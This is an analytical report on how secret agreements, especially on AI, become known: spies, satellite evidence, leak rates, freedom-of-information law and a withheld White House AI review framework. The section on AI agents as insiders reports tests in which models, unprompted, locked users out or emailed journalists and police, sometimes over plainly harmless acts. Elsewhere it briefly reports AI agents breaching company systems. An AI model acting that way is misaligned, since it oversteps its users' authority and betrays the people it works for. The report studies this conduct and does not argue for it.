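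These famous cases are a poor guide to how often agencies get it right. The researcher Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. Since the 1960s, however, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. So an agency that sees no hidden data centre is probably right that there isn't one, but when it is wrong about a rival, it has more likely missed something than imagined it. Agencies also have spies and intercepted messages, so outsiders with only open sources would presumably do worse.

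The evidence on trade records is mixed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year project that used machine learning to search public records for risky nuclear trade. The project found 50 new leads in one set of more than four million records, and it identified at least ten entities that the US government later added to an export control list. But Bollfrass found that agencies were less accurate about nuclear programmes that imported a lot. Trade records may be more useful for identifying suspicious buyers than for working out what those buyers are making.

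### Actions and terms

These methods detect what people build, buy or stop doing, but they seldom reveal what anyone promised. A photograph of Dimona could show a building but not the terms of France's help. In 1963 anyone near the right road in Turkey could have watched trucks take the Jupiter missiles away, yet for years Washington could still deny that their removal was linked to Cuba.

Open evidence can therefore suggest that an agreement exists and sometimes reveal some of its terms. If two rivals secretly capped their data centres at 300 MW and each kept building sites just below that size, an observer could guess the approximate cap, but not how long it lasted, what exceptions it had or what would happen to a party that cheated. Other agreements, such as a promise to warn a rival about a dangerous model, would leave nothing to photograph. Reviews under the White House framework would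 also be hard to spot, because a delay of up to 30 days could look like an ordinary change of launch date.

An agreement that is easy to check from space is also easy for outsiders to notice. Under some nuclear treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to track each other's weapons, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Those treaties were public, so it didn't matter if others were watching too. If two governments secretly limited the size of data centres and checked by satellite, anyone who bought the same images could see the same buildings.

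### If two rivals stopped in the same month

If an American and a Chinese developer both halted their large training runs in the same month, satellite images might not show it. FAS finds these images much better for following construction than for following activity in a finished building. A developer that stops training can also use the same chips to serve customers, which would keep the cooling fans running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image that showed which parts of a site were active, but heat doesn't show what the chips are computing. A small drop in use also means little, because data centres typically use only 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. An observer would probably have to rely on slower signs, such as cancelled chip orders, fewer job adverts, or new models that don't appear when expected.

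The observer would then have to exclude several innocent explanations.

| Explanation | What else the observer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A shortage of chips or power | Other developers slow down too, and prices rise |
| Both had finished a run and moved on to testing | New models appear within a few months |
| Investors became more cautious | Both companies cut their spending on equipment |
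| A new law or export rule | A published text with a matching date |
| A safety incident that worried both | News reports shortly before the halt |
| The runs moved to unknown sites | Chip purchases continue as before |

Pauses by a single company are normal. Microsoft, for example, paused construction on the second phase of its Wisconsin data centre in January 2025, and Epoch AI took this as a sign that the work would finish late.

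Two developers could halt in the same month without having coordinated. As a rough illustration, suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of halting in a given month for its own reasons, so the chance that both do so by coincidence is 0.25 per cent. Suppose there is also a 0.5 per cent chance that one outside event stops both, and a 0.1 per cent chance that they deliberately coordinate a halt. These chances add up to 0.85 per cent, so if both stop, the chance that they coordinated is 0.1 divided by 0.85, or about 12 per cent.

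If both are still stopped three months later, the chance of coordination rises to 60 per cent, assuming that each ordinary cause has a 50 per cent chance of ending in any month and that a coordinated halt continues. It rises to 96 per cent if the observer can also rule out a shared outside cause. The inputs are invented, but with any similar numbers a long halt is much stronger evidence than a matching start date.

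Watching more companies also produces more coincidences. A dozen developers form 66 pairs, and at these rates about two pairs a year would stop in the same month by chance.

Even 96 per cent would not prove an agreement, because rivals can coordinate without one. The American developer might stop for its own reasons, and the Chinese developer might then see less need to hurry and stop as well. Each would then hold back for as long as the other did. The American and Soviet governments' silence about Soviet pilots in Korea seems to have worked in much this way. From outside, this looks the same as a secret deal, and an observer would need a document or a person who was involved to tell the difference. A reporter who already has two names and a date can more easily find one, so open evidence can also make a leak by an insider more likely.

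The parties could make the pattern harder to see by halting a few months apart and giving separate, boring reasons, much as American officials described the removal of the Jupiters as modernisation. The developer who stopped first would have to trust the other to follow.

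## Espionage, hacking and the use of AI to find secrets

A spy who steals a secret agreement usually tells only the government that employs him. If that government published the text, the victim would start looking for the spy, who might then be unable to steal more documents. A rival can therefore know of an agreement long before voters do, and the parties may still believe it is secret.

Suppose foreign intelligence services steal an agreement at an average rate of 0.1 times a year, and publish one in ten of the things they steal. After five years, there is a 39 per cent chance that a foreign service has the agreement, but only a 5 per cent chance that theft has made it public. These numbers are invented, but theft should add much less to the public leak rate (λ) than to the chance that a rival knows.

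People who steal secrets sometimes publish them. In February 2014 somebody posted a recording of a private telephone call in which two American diplomats discussed who should join Ukraine's next government, and the American government suspected Russia. A third country that felt threatened by a secret American and Chinese deal on AI might steal and publish the details to wreck it.

### The Manhattan Project

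The American programme to build the atomic bomb is the best-known case of a secret that rivals learned long before the public. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the Soviet spies in the project, reports that fewer than one employee in a thousand spied for Moscow, but that together they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two sources reassured the Soviet scientists that the design was not an FBI trick, and they copied it for their first test in August 1949. Other spies provided plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and small samples of uranium.

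Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. David Holloway estimates that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. Michael Gordin doubts that the stolen data saved any time, because the scientists checked it so laboriously, but he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. A stolen agreement would need much less work, because it might be only a few pages long and a rival wouldn't have to build anything from it.

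Counterintelligence failed partly because the FBI and army intelligence, which shared the job of catching spies, were hostile to each other. The project also needed the best physicists it could get, and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union, then an ally. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried less about spies than about Congress, which might cut off the money or investigate him after the war. He later told a congressional hearing that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty.

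The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose work the study draws on, concludes that the Manhattan Project kept out German and Japanese spies and hid its existence from the American public and most politicians. Only a few congressional leaders knew what its funding was for. Harry Truman learned the details after he became president in April 1945. By then, Soviet intelligence had been following the project for years.

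Precautions against leaks to journalists may therefore do little to stop spies. A spy is unlikely to gossip or call a reporter, and may seem unusually discreet. Telling fewer people reduces the risk of both leaks and spying, but it would not have stopped Fuchs, whose work required him to know the design.

The theft itself then became a secret. In 1949 American and British investigators identified Fuchs by comparing the cover names in decrypted Soviet cables with what they knew of his movements, and he confessed the following year. Hall did not confess, and the US government also had reasons to keep quiet. It could not use the cables in court and did not want Moscow to know that it could read them, so it let him go. The public learned about him only in 1995, more than forty years later, when the government declassified the cables.

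Thefts that are discovered can damage later agreements. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites research suggesting that the exposure of the spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have made governments less willing to put nuclear weapons under international control. Two rivals negotiating a limit on AI will presumably spy on each other throughout the talks, and either could discover the other's spying at a bad time.

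### How exposed AI companies are

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after it was installed, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors say meetings in the room often covered confidential research and the company's dealings with governments, so a recording could have captured discussion of a secret agreement. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

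The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting conversations, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported. Prosecutors opposed bail partly because of his links to Saudi Arabia, his home country. The judge granted bail on 24 November and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now" (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The trial is due to start in January 2027. Nobody has shown publicly what the recordings were for, so the case is evidence that a device can get into such a room, but not yet of foreign espionage.

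In late October a security start-up called Cathedral reported that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves, had entered Anthropic's business systems. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, the agents got in through third-party software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and staff messages, some of them about advanced models. Cathedral presented the breach as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced companies.

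Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact and account details. It says Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also says its source code, its model weights and customers' conversations with its models were never exposed, and that it has found no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Anthropic also accused the start-up of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

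The *Washington Post* asked Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

Cathedral's agents found meeting transcripts and staff messages, which is where a secret agreement would turn up. It is reassuring that the weights stayed out of reach, but the agreement wouldn't be stored there.

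The same gap appears in the usual way of rating AI companies' security. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have proposed five levels for protecting model weights. The lowest, SL1, should stop hobby hackers and untargeted attacks. SL3 should also stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and SL4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hackers as well. SL5 should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. AI Frontiers describes such an operation as the work of 1,000 or more people, some of them trying to recruit the company's staff.

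Companies seldom publish independent ratings on this scale, so outsiders can't tell exactly where each one stands now. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said they weren't designed to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that same month that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure attackers couldn't extract sensitive information. He also said the SL5 rules would apply only to the small groups who work directly on the most advanced models. The lawyers and policy staff who know about a secret agreement would probably work outside that protection, even at a company that reached SL5.

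### Faster searches and fewer staff

AI helps people who are looking for secrets. OpenAI says it used its own models to identify the recording device and work out where it had come from. The investigators who caught Fuchs had to compare a few clues with the lives of many scientists. An AI system could make the same kind of comparison for every official in a ministry, using travel records, calendars and published speeches.

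Better searches also make old thefts more dangerous. An agency that copied a million emails in 2020 may never have had enough analysts to read them. If it now uses AI to read them, it could find an agreement that the parties had stopped worrying about. Improving their security now would not help, because the agency already has the emails.

AI can also help keep an agreement secret by doing work that used to require staff. A secret agreement needs people to translate drafts, compare technical annexes, keep records and go through compliance data, and each of them is an insider. Suppose automation cuts the number of insiders from 200 to 40. At the highest leak rate that Grimes estimated from the three scandals he studied, the chance of exposure within five years would fall from 22 per cent to 5 per cent.

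That is probably too optimistic. The 40 who remain would be mostly ministers, executives and negotiators, whom automation can't replace, and senior officials leak more than junior ones. If those 40 had accounted for half of the original leak rate, the risk would fall only to about 12 per cent.

Smaller teams also make wrongdoing easier to hide. A company that wanted to break an agreement would once have needed dozens of engineers, any of whom might object. With AI agents doing most of the work, a few executives might be enough.

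### A model of hiding and detecting

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) use a mathematical model to study what happens when technologies for hiding a nuclear weapons programme improve faster or slower than technologies for detecting one. A hidden programme is a covert violation rather than a secret agreement, but secret agreements involve a similar race between hiding and detection.

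The model scores detection and hiding on an arbitrary scale. Detection starts at 50 and hiding at 20, because inspectors and spies have the advantage today. The difference between the scores determines the chance that a secret programme is caught. In the version where this chance never falls below 10 per cent, it is about 98 per cent when detection leads by ten points and about 12 per cent when it trails by ten. In the model, states start one secret programme every 20 years on average.

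The hiding score rises smoothly and levels off at 120, because companies constantly improve AI, 3D printing and similar tools for commercial reasons. The detection score rises in steps, because governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991. In the normal case, the detection score gains five points in year three and four points in year seven. In a crash programme, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and each point of advantage also counts for more.

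The table gives the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years. The last two columns also assume that states become up to four times as likely to try to start a programme when hiding is far ahead of detection.

| Early growth of hiding technology | Normal detection | Crash programme | Normal detection, states seize the chance | Crash programme, states seize the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
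| Doubles every 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Doubles every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

A crash programme almost removes the risk if hiding improves slowly, but makes little difference if hiding improves as fast as some AI abilities were improving in 2025. By the model's equations, hiding that improves this fast overtakes detection after about 13 months normally and about 17 months with the crash programme. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments in that case would gain more from controlling the spread of the technology or reducing states' reasons to want the bomb. They also find that when hiding improves quickly, upgrading two years earlier helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

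Much of this follows from the numbers Allison and Herzog chose. Hiding can reach 120, while detection reaches only 82 even with the crash programme, so hiding will exceed detection if it rises fast enough. They describe the model as a way to organise thinking, not to predict, and say that political motives, which it mostly leaves out, matter a great deal.

The assumption about steps also fits AI less well, because the private researchers who look for data centres can improve their methods without waiting for a crisis or a treaty conference. Hiding has physical limits too, since replacing a hundred engineers with an AI system doesn't reduce the heat from 100,000 chips. But when an agreement leaves no physical trace, automation removes witnesses, and detection depends mainly on access to people and documents.

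### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent that translates a secret agreement or checks compliance with it has to read it, which makes the agent an insider by the definition used so far. It lacks some human motives for leaking, such as advancing a career or impressing a reporter, and it may keep no memory of the document after the task. But the company that runs the model may keep a record of everything the agent read, which would make the staff who can open that record possible insiders too. A ministry could avoid this by running the model on its own computers.

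An agent might also report what it reads without being asked. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests of Claude Opus 4 in staged situations where users were doing something seriously wrong. When the model had control of a computer and instructions to take the initiative, it sometimes locked the users out or emailed journalists and law enforcement.

Later that year Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested models from several developers more systematically. They gave agents ordinary office tasks involving files that contained evidence of misconduct, and recorded whether the agents reported it to outsiders without being asked. Reporting rates varied widely between model families, and rose substantially when agents were told to act morally. Agents reported less often when the task was more complex, or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure. In separate tests, Anthropic found that models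 sometimes tried to report things that were plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets.

No single rate from these experiments would apply to a real agreement, because small changes in the instructions changed the results so much. The models are also a year or more old. Still, the tests on harmless acts are worrying for anyone planning a legitimate secret, because an agent that sees only part of the file could mistake a safety agreement between competitors for a cartel, or one with a rival government for treason.

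Copies of one model, given the same documents and instructions, are also likely to make similar decisions, so adding copies doesn't raise the risk of disclosure in the way that adding people does. If 1,000 people each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of disclosing a secret, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. Extra copies of a model add little risk if the model is disposed to keep the secret. But if it is disposed to report, almost any copy that reads the agreement may do so, and replacing one copy with another won't help.

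The parties can test beforehand whether an AI model would disclose a secret agreement, which they can't do with human insiders who might object to it. They can show the model thousands of invented agreements and count how often it tries to disclose one. The result would be less reliable if the model detected the test and behaved differently. The parties would also learn little about whether outsiders could trick the model into handing over the document.

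The simplest precaution is to give an agent no way to send messages outside. That works for translation, but an agent that checks compliance has to be able to report cheating to someone, and both parties have to agree on who that is.

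## Disclosure laws and the unpublished US framework for reviewing AI models

Some agreements become public because a law requires one of the parties to disclose them. Governments have written such laws for about a century, but most apply to agreements between states, so they do little to expose an arrangement between a government and AI companies, such as the White House framework.

### Laws on agreements between states

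Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant required members to register every new treaty with the League, which would publish it. No treaty was to be binding until it was registered, so a state that hid a treaty would be unable to hold its partner to it. But the rule also rewarded bad faith, because a state could sign a treaty, avoid registering it, and later claim that it had never been bound. Lawyers disagreed about whether to read the clause literally, and governments mostly continued to treat unregistered treaties as binding.

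Article 102 of the UN Charter, which replaced Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant in 1945, still requires states to register treaties, but the only penalty for not registering one is that the parties can't rely on it before UN bodies. Two governments hiding a deal would probably not want to argue about it at the International Court of Justice, so they lose very little by not registering it.

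The International Court of Justice hasn't made the duty to register treaties any stricter. In 1994 it considered the minutes of a meeting, which the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain had signed in December 1990 and Qatar had registered six months later. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to sign a legally binding agreement. The Court ruled that the minutes were binding because of their terms, and that registering an agreement late, or not at all, doesn't make it less binding. Officials who think they are writing an informal note about AI may therefore be writing a treaty that they have a duty to register.

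American law is stricter. In 1969 and 1970, a Senate subcommittee discovered that the executive branch had made military commitments in countries such as Laos and Thailand without telling most of Congress. Congress responded in 1972 with what is now the Case–Zablocki Act. The act required the State Department to send Congress the text of every binding international agreement that had not gone to the Senate as a treaty, within 60 days after the agreement took effect.

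Congress widened the act in December 2022, and the changes took effect the following September. The State Department now has to report every month, explain the legal authority for each agreement, and normally publish the text on its website within about four months. The act also covers non-binding arrangements with foreign governments and other foreign bodies, but only if they could have a significant impact on US foreign policy or if a leading member of one of the two foreign affairs committees asks about them in writing, which requires knowing that they exist.

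The amended act still has two large gaps. Classified agreements go to Congress but not to the public, and the act doesn't cover non-binding arrangements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. If the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry informally agreed to keep AI out of some weapons, the act might never apply. A binding but classified cap on training runs would have to go to Congress, so legislators and their staff, including members of the opposing party, would know about it.

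### The Freedom of Information Act

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency has 20 working days to decide on most requests, and the requester can sue if it refuses or doesn't answer. Nine exemptions allow agencies to withhold records, including properly classified information (Exemption 1), information that another law protects (Exemption 3), confidential business information (Exemption 4), and internal discussions or legal advice (Exemption 5). If only part of a document is exempt, the agency has to release the rest, provided it can separate the two.

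In a lawsuit, the agency usually has to list the records it withholds and give its reasons for each. This list, called a Vaughn index after a 1973 case, often gives the date, length and subject of documents the public has not seen.

FOIA is weakest against what Pozen calls deep secrets, because a requester has to know roughly what to ask for. If admitting that a record exists would reveal a secret, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny that the record exists. The act also doesn't apply to companies, foreign governments, Congress or the president's closest advisers. The table shows how the three laws would apply to four possible agreements.

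| Agreement | UN registration | Case–Zablocki Act | FOIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding US–China cap on training runs | Required, with a weak penalty | Applies, but only Congress sees it if it is classified | Applies, unless exempt |
| Non-binding US–China understanding | Not required | Applies if it is significant and not made under defence or intelligence authority | Applies, unless exempt |
| US government and American AI companies | Not required | Does not apply | Applies, unless exempt |
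| Two American AI companies | Not required | Does not apply | Applies only to records that reach an agency |

FOIA is also slow. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a small White House office that holds the AI framework, lists 13 new requests in the third quarter of the 2026 financial year and a backlog of 144 in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026).

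### From the June order to the August meeting

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. The results determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before release. Selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq.

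The order rules out compulsory licensing, as a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stresses. But companies soon had reason to wonder how voluntary the arrangement was. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. In response, the company suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to release its new models only to partners the government had vetted. This account comes from the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued for the framework's text.

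The framework was due by 1 August, and the government's copy is dated 31 July. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was complete but wouldn't say what it contained. The order had classified the test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework, so many observers expected to see it. The official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

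On Tuesday the White House went through the framework with staff from selected companies. It did not let them scan or photograph the document, so they had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Officials told the companies they wouldn't publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event later in the month to promote it, Semafor reported.

By the end of the day reporters had the main terms from several people who had attended or been briefed, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August described them. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict access even for employees, and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration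 would carry out the review, and they wanted models as close to release as possible. The framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once developers have released them.

The secret was therefore shallow from the start, and its gist leaked within hours of the meeting. That is much faster than the leak rates estimated earlier would suggest. If 100 people knew the terms by 4 August, which is a guess, then at the highest rate Grimes found, the chance that any of them would talk on a given day is about one in 15,000, but several talked on the first day. His rates come from secrets whose insiders risked their careers by disclosing them, often to a public that suspected nothing. In this case, the White House had announced the subject, reporters knew which companies to call, and an official had implied that the document wasn't classified.

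The framework's exact wording was much better protected than its main points. An attendee could easily tell a reporter that open models were exempt, but could not reproduce seven pages from memory. The ban on photographs worked in much the same way as Robert Kennedy's refusal to keep Khrushchev's letter. It did not rule out a leak, because the companies that had commented on the draft presumably had copies. But a company that gave its copy to a newspaper would have risked its relations with officials who might soon be reviewing its next model.

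More of the framework's contents came out over the following weeks. On 5 August, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. In September, Axios learned that the final version had no process for telling the public about incidents that advanced models cause before their release. The need for one had become obvious in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

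The framework may not have contained some of what outsiders still wanted to know. People who had seen it told Axios that it didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One of them summarised the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". They also couldn't say how a company should approach the government or who would review its model. Publishing the framework would not have answered those questions, but it would have let everyone see that they were still open. In October Conner also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would matter to any other country that tests American models before release.

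### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four agencies: ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse announced in July, which works with AI companies to find and fix security flaws in software.

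Protect Democracy asked for a fast-track decision, which agencies have to make within ten days. ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. OSTP asked the group to send the request by another route. The other two agencies didn't acknowledge the request in time. On 1 September the group sued and asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month.

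It argued that release was urgent because the records would soon lose most of their value. Models were already going through the review, and California's legislature was voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Congress also had to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to lapse on 30 September. The act protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and GOLD EAGLE depends on it. Judges have ordered quick releases for similar reasons, for instance before the end of the 2020 census. Pozen's point about timing also applies here, since a text can't change a decision that has already been made when it is released.

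The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report to the court. On 30 October the government responded that everything it had found was exempt. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal to produce key documents despite the agreement. Protect Democracy posted the government's letter and its Vaughn index online. The table is based on the account of the index in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

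| Records withheld | Pages | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | Classified, protected by another law, internal or privileged |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal or privileged |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | Classified, protected by another law, confidential business information |

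Even this refusal revealed the framework's title, date and length. The messages to companies show that officials were approving trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework, which fits the reports about OpenAI in June. They were still approving partners in mid-September, so the arrangement was in use. The record the government offered on the framework's legal authority was a draft order from nine days before the president signed the final version, with discussion between ONCD and government lawyers. The index doesn't mention any fuller legal opinion.

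The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what the official told Axios in August. Perhaps the official spoke imprecisely or didn't know it was classified. Officials may also have classified it after August. The 2009 order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a record, if a senior official takes part. Or the framework may have been classified all along, and the people at the August meeting had security clearances. The letter's reference to "grave damage to national security" doesn't show which explanation is right.

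This matters because the government's other grounds for withholding the seven pages look weaker. Exemption 5 is meant to protect advice and drafts within the government, but the White House had finished this document and shown it to companies. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the Obama administration to release a presidential directive on foreign development that agencies were already following. She rejected the claim that the presidential communications privilege covered it, and warned against governing by secret law. But that directive was unclassified. Judges rarely overrule the executive on whether disclosure would harm national security, and the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a document.

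By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, and no copy of the text seems to have surfaced by early December. The refusal came twelve weeks after the request, almost enough time for the government to complete three consecutive 30-day reviews.

### The Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies

Another FOIA lawsuit did produce text. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI prototypes for military use. It announced the deals at the time but gave few details. The Intercept sued for the documents with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described them on 8 September 2026, nearly 14 months after the companies signed.

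The documents showed much more than the announcements had. All four contracts have a clause that sets up a two-way exchange of information between the company and the military. The prototypes were intended for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". The release included one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. By then, Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing publicly for months over whether the company could limit military uses of its models, but voters had not seen the contract in dispute.

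One of the released pages started a dispute about what the parties had agreed. An updated version of OpenAI's contract calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom turns down the military's requests. OpenAI says it rejected this wording when the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, and that the final contract doesn't contain it. But Biddle (2026) points out in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government had also signed a separate page on 6 February that refers to a version with the same number as the disputed one.

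A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released version was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. An official may well have put the wrong file in the release, since contracts go through many versions, but so much is blacked out that a reader can't check. Anyone who obtains a secret AI agreement from an archive or a leaker may also be unsure whether it contains the terms that were signed.

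### Why one request produced text and the other did not

In both cases, the government announced the agreement almost as soon as it existed, and an outline followed quickly. Neither agreement's full wording has become public. Parts of the Pentagon contracts were available after 14 months, but none of the framework's wording was available after four.

The Intercept's request had some advantages. Procurement contracts are routine records, and agencies have long experience releasing them with the prices and technical details removed. The Pentagon contracts were also more than a year old when they came out, while the framework was new and in use. Classification explains only part of the difference, because The Intercept received part of a contract for work on classified networks. The important difference may be that the Pentagon reviewed its pages and blacked out passages, whereas the White House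 said none of its 60 pages contained a passage it could separate and release.

Both requesters knew what to ask for because officials had announced it, so neither case tests whether a law can expose an agreement that nobody suspects. If the White House had negotiated the framework without a public order and had told each company separately, Protect Democracy would not have known what to request on 7 August. FOIA mostly helps people obtain part of the text of an agreement whose gist they already know from a leak or an announcement.

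### Is the secrecy justified?

In August the White House gave no reason for keeping the framework private and declined to comment, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October it gave legal reasons, which are much stronger for some of the records than for others.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the names of the trusted partners. The government says it drew them from confidential customer lists that AI companies had submitted for national security purposes. A company has a commercial interest in keeping its customers' names from competitors. Foreign hackers could also use a published list to identify organisations with access to a powerful model that wasn't yet on sale, and some of those organisations are probably easier to break into than the developer.

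The harm from publishing the framework itself is less clear. The details most useful to an adversary, such as which hacking skills the government tests for and where it sets the threshold, are classified separately under the June order. If the framework's seven pages repeat any of them, the government could black out those passages and still release the exemption for open models, which newspapers have already reported. Officials might also prefer not to publish rules while they are still changing them, as the talk of adding open models suggests they were. That is a reason to delay publication, not to refuse it, and the government can publish a revised version at any time.

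Critics from different political camps have objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The government's treatment of Anthropic in June partly supports his complaint. Its directive relied on export-control law, not the framework, but it showed developers what the government could do to a company that didn't cooperate.

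A second complaint is that secrecy favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that only big companies have read the rules, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Smaller labs told Fortune (2026) that customers might come to prefer closed models with the government's approval. The immediate harm to these labs is probably modest, because few of them build models advanced enough for the framework to cover. But a small lab that expects to reach the frontier next year has to plan its security, launch dates and contracts without knowing what the review requires. The choice of trusted partners could matter more, because a bank or software company that gets a new model a month before its rivals has an advantage, and the rivals can't find out how to qualify.

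The secrecy could also defeat the framework's purpose. Joining is voluntary, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that hadn't been briefed on the framework might stay out because they knew too little about it.

Protect Democracy itself objects that nobody outside the executive can check how it uses this power. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that officials are now choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) posted a letter to the president from a left–right coalition. The coalition praised the administration's efforts on AI safety but asked it to publish the framework. Many of these critics want the government to test frontier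 models but object to the secrecy, which suggests that publishing the framework would lose it little support and might gain it some.

The administration has made a voluntary AI agreement in public. On 29 September the president announced an accord with the heads of leading AI companies and told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan that includes independent audits and internal controls.

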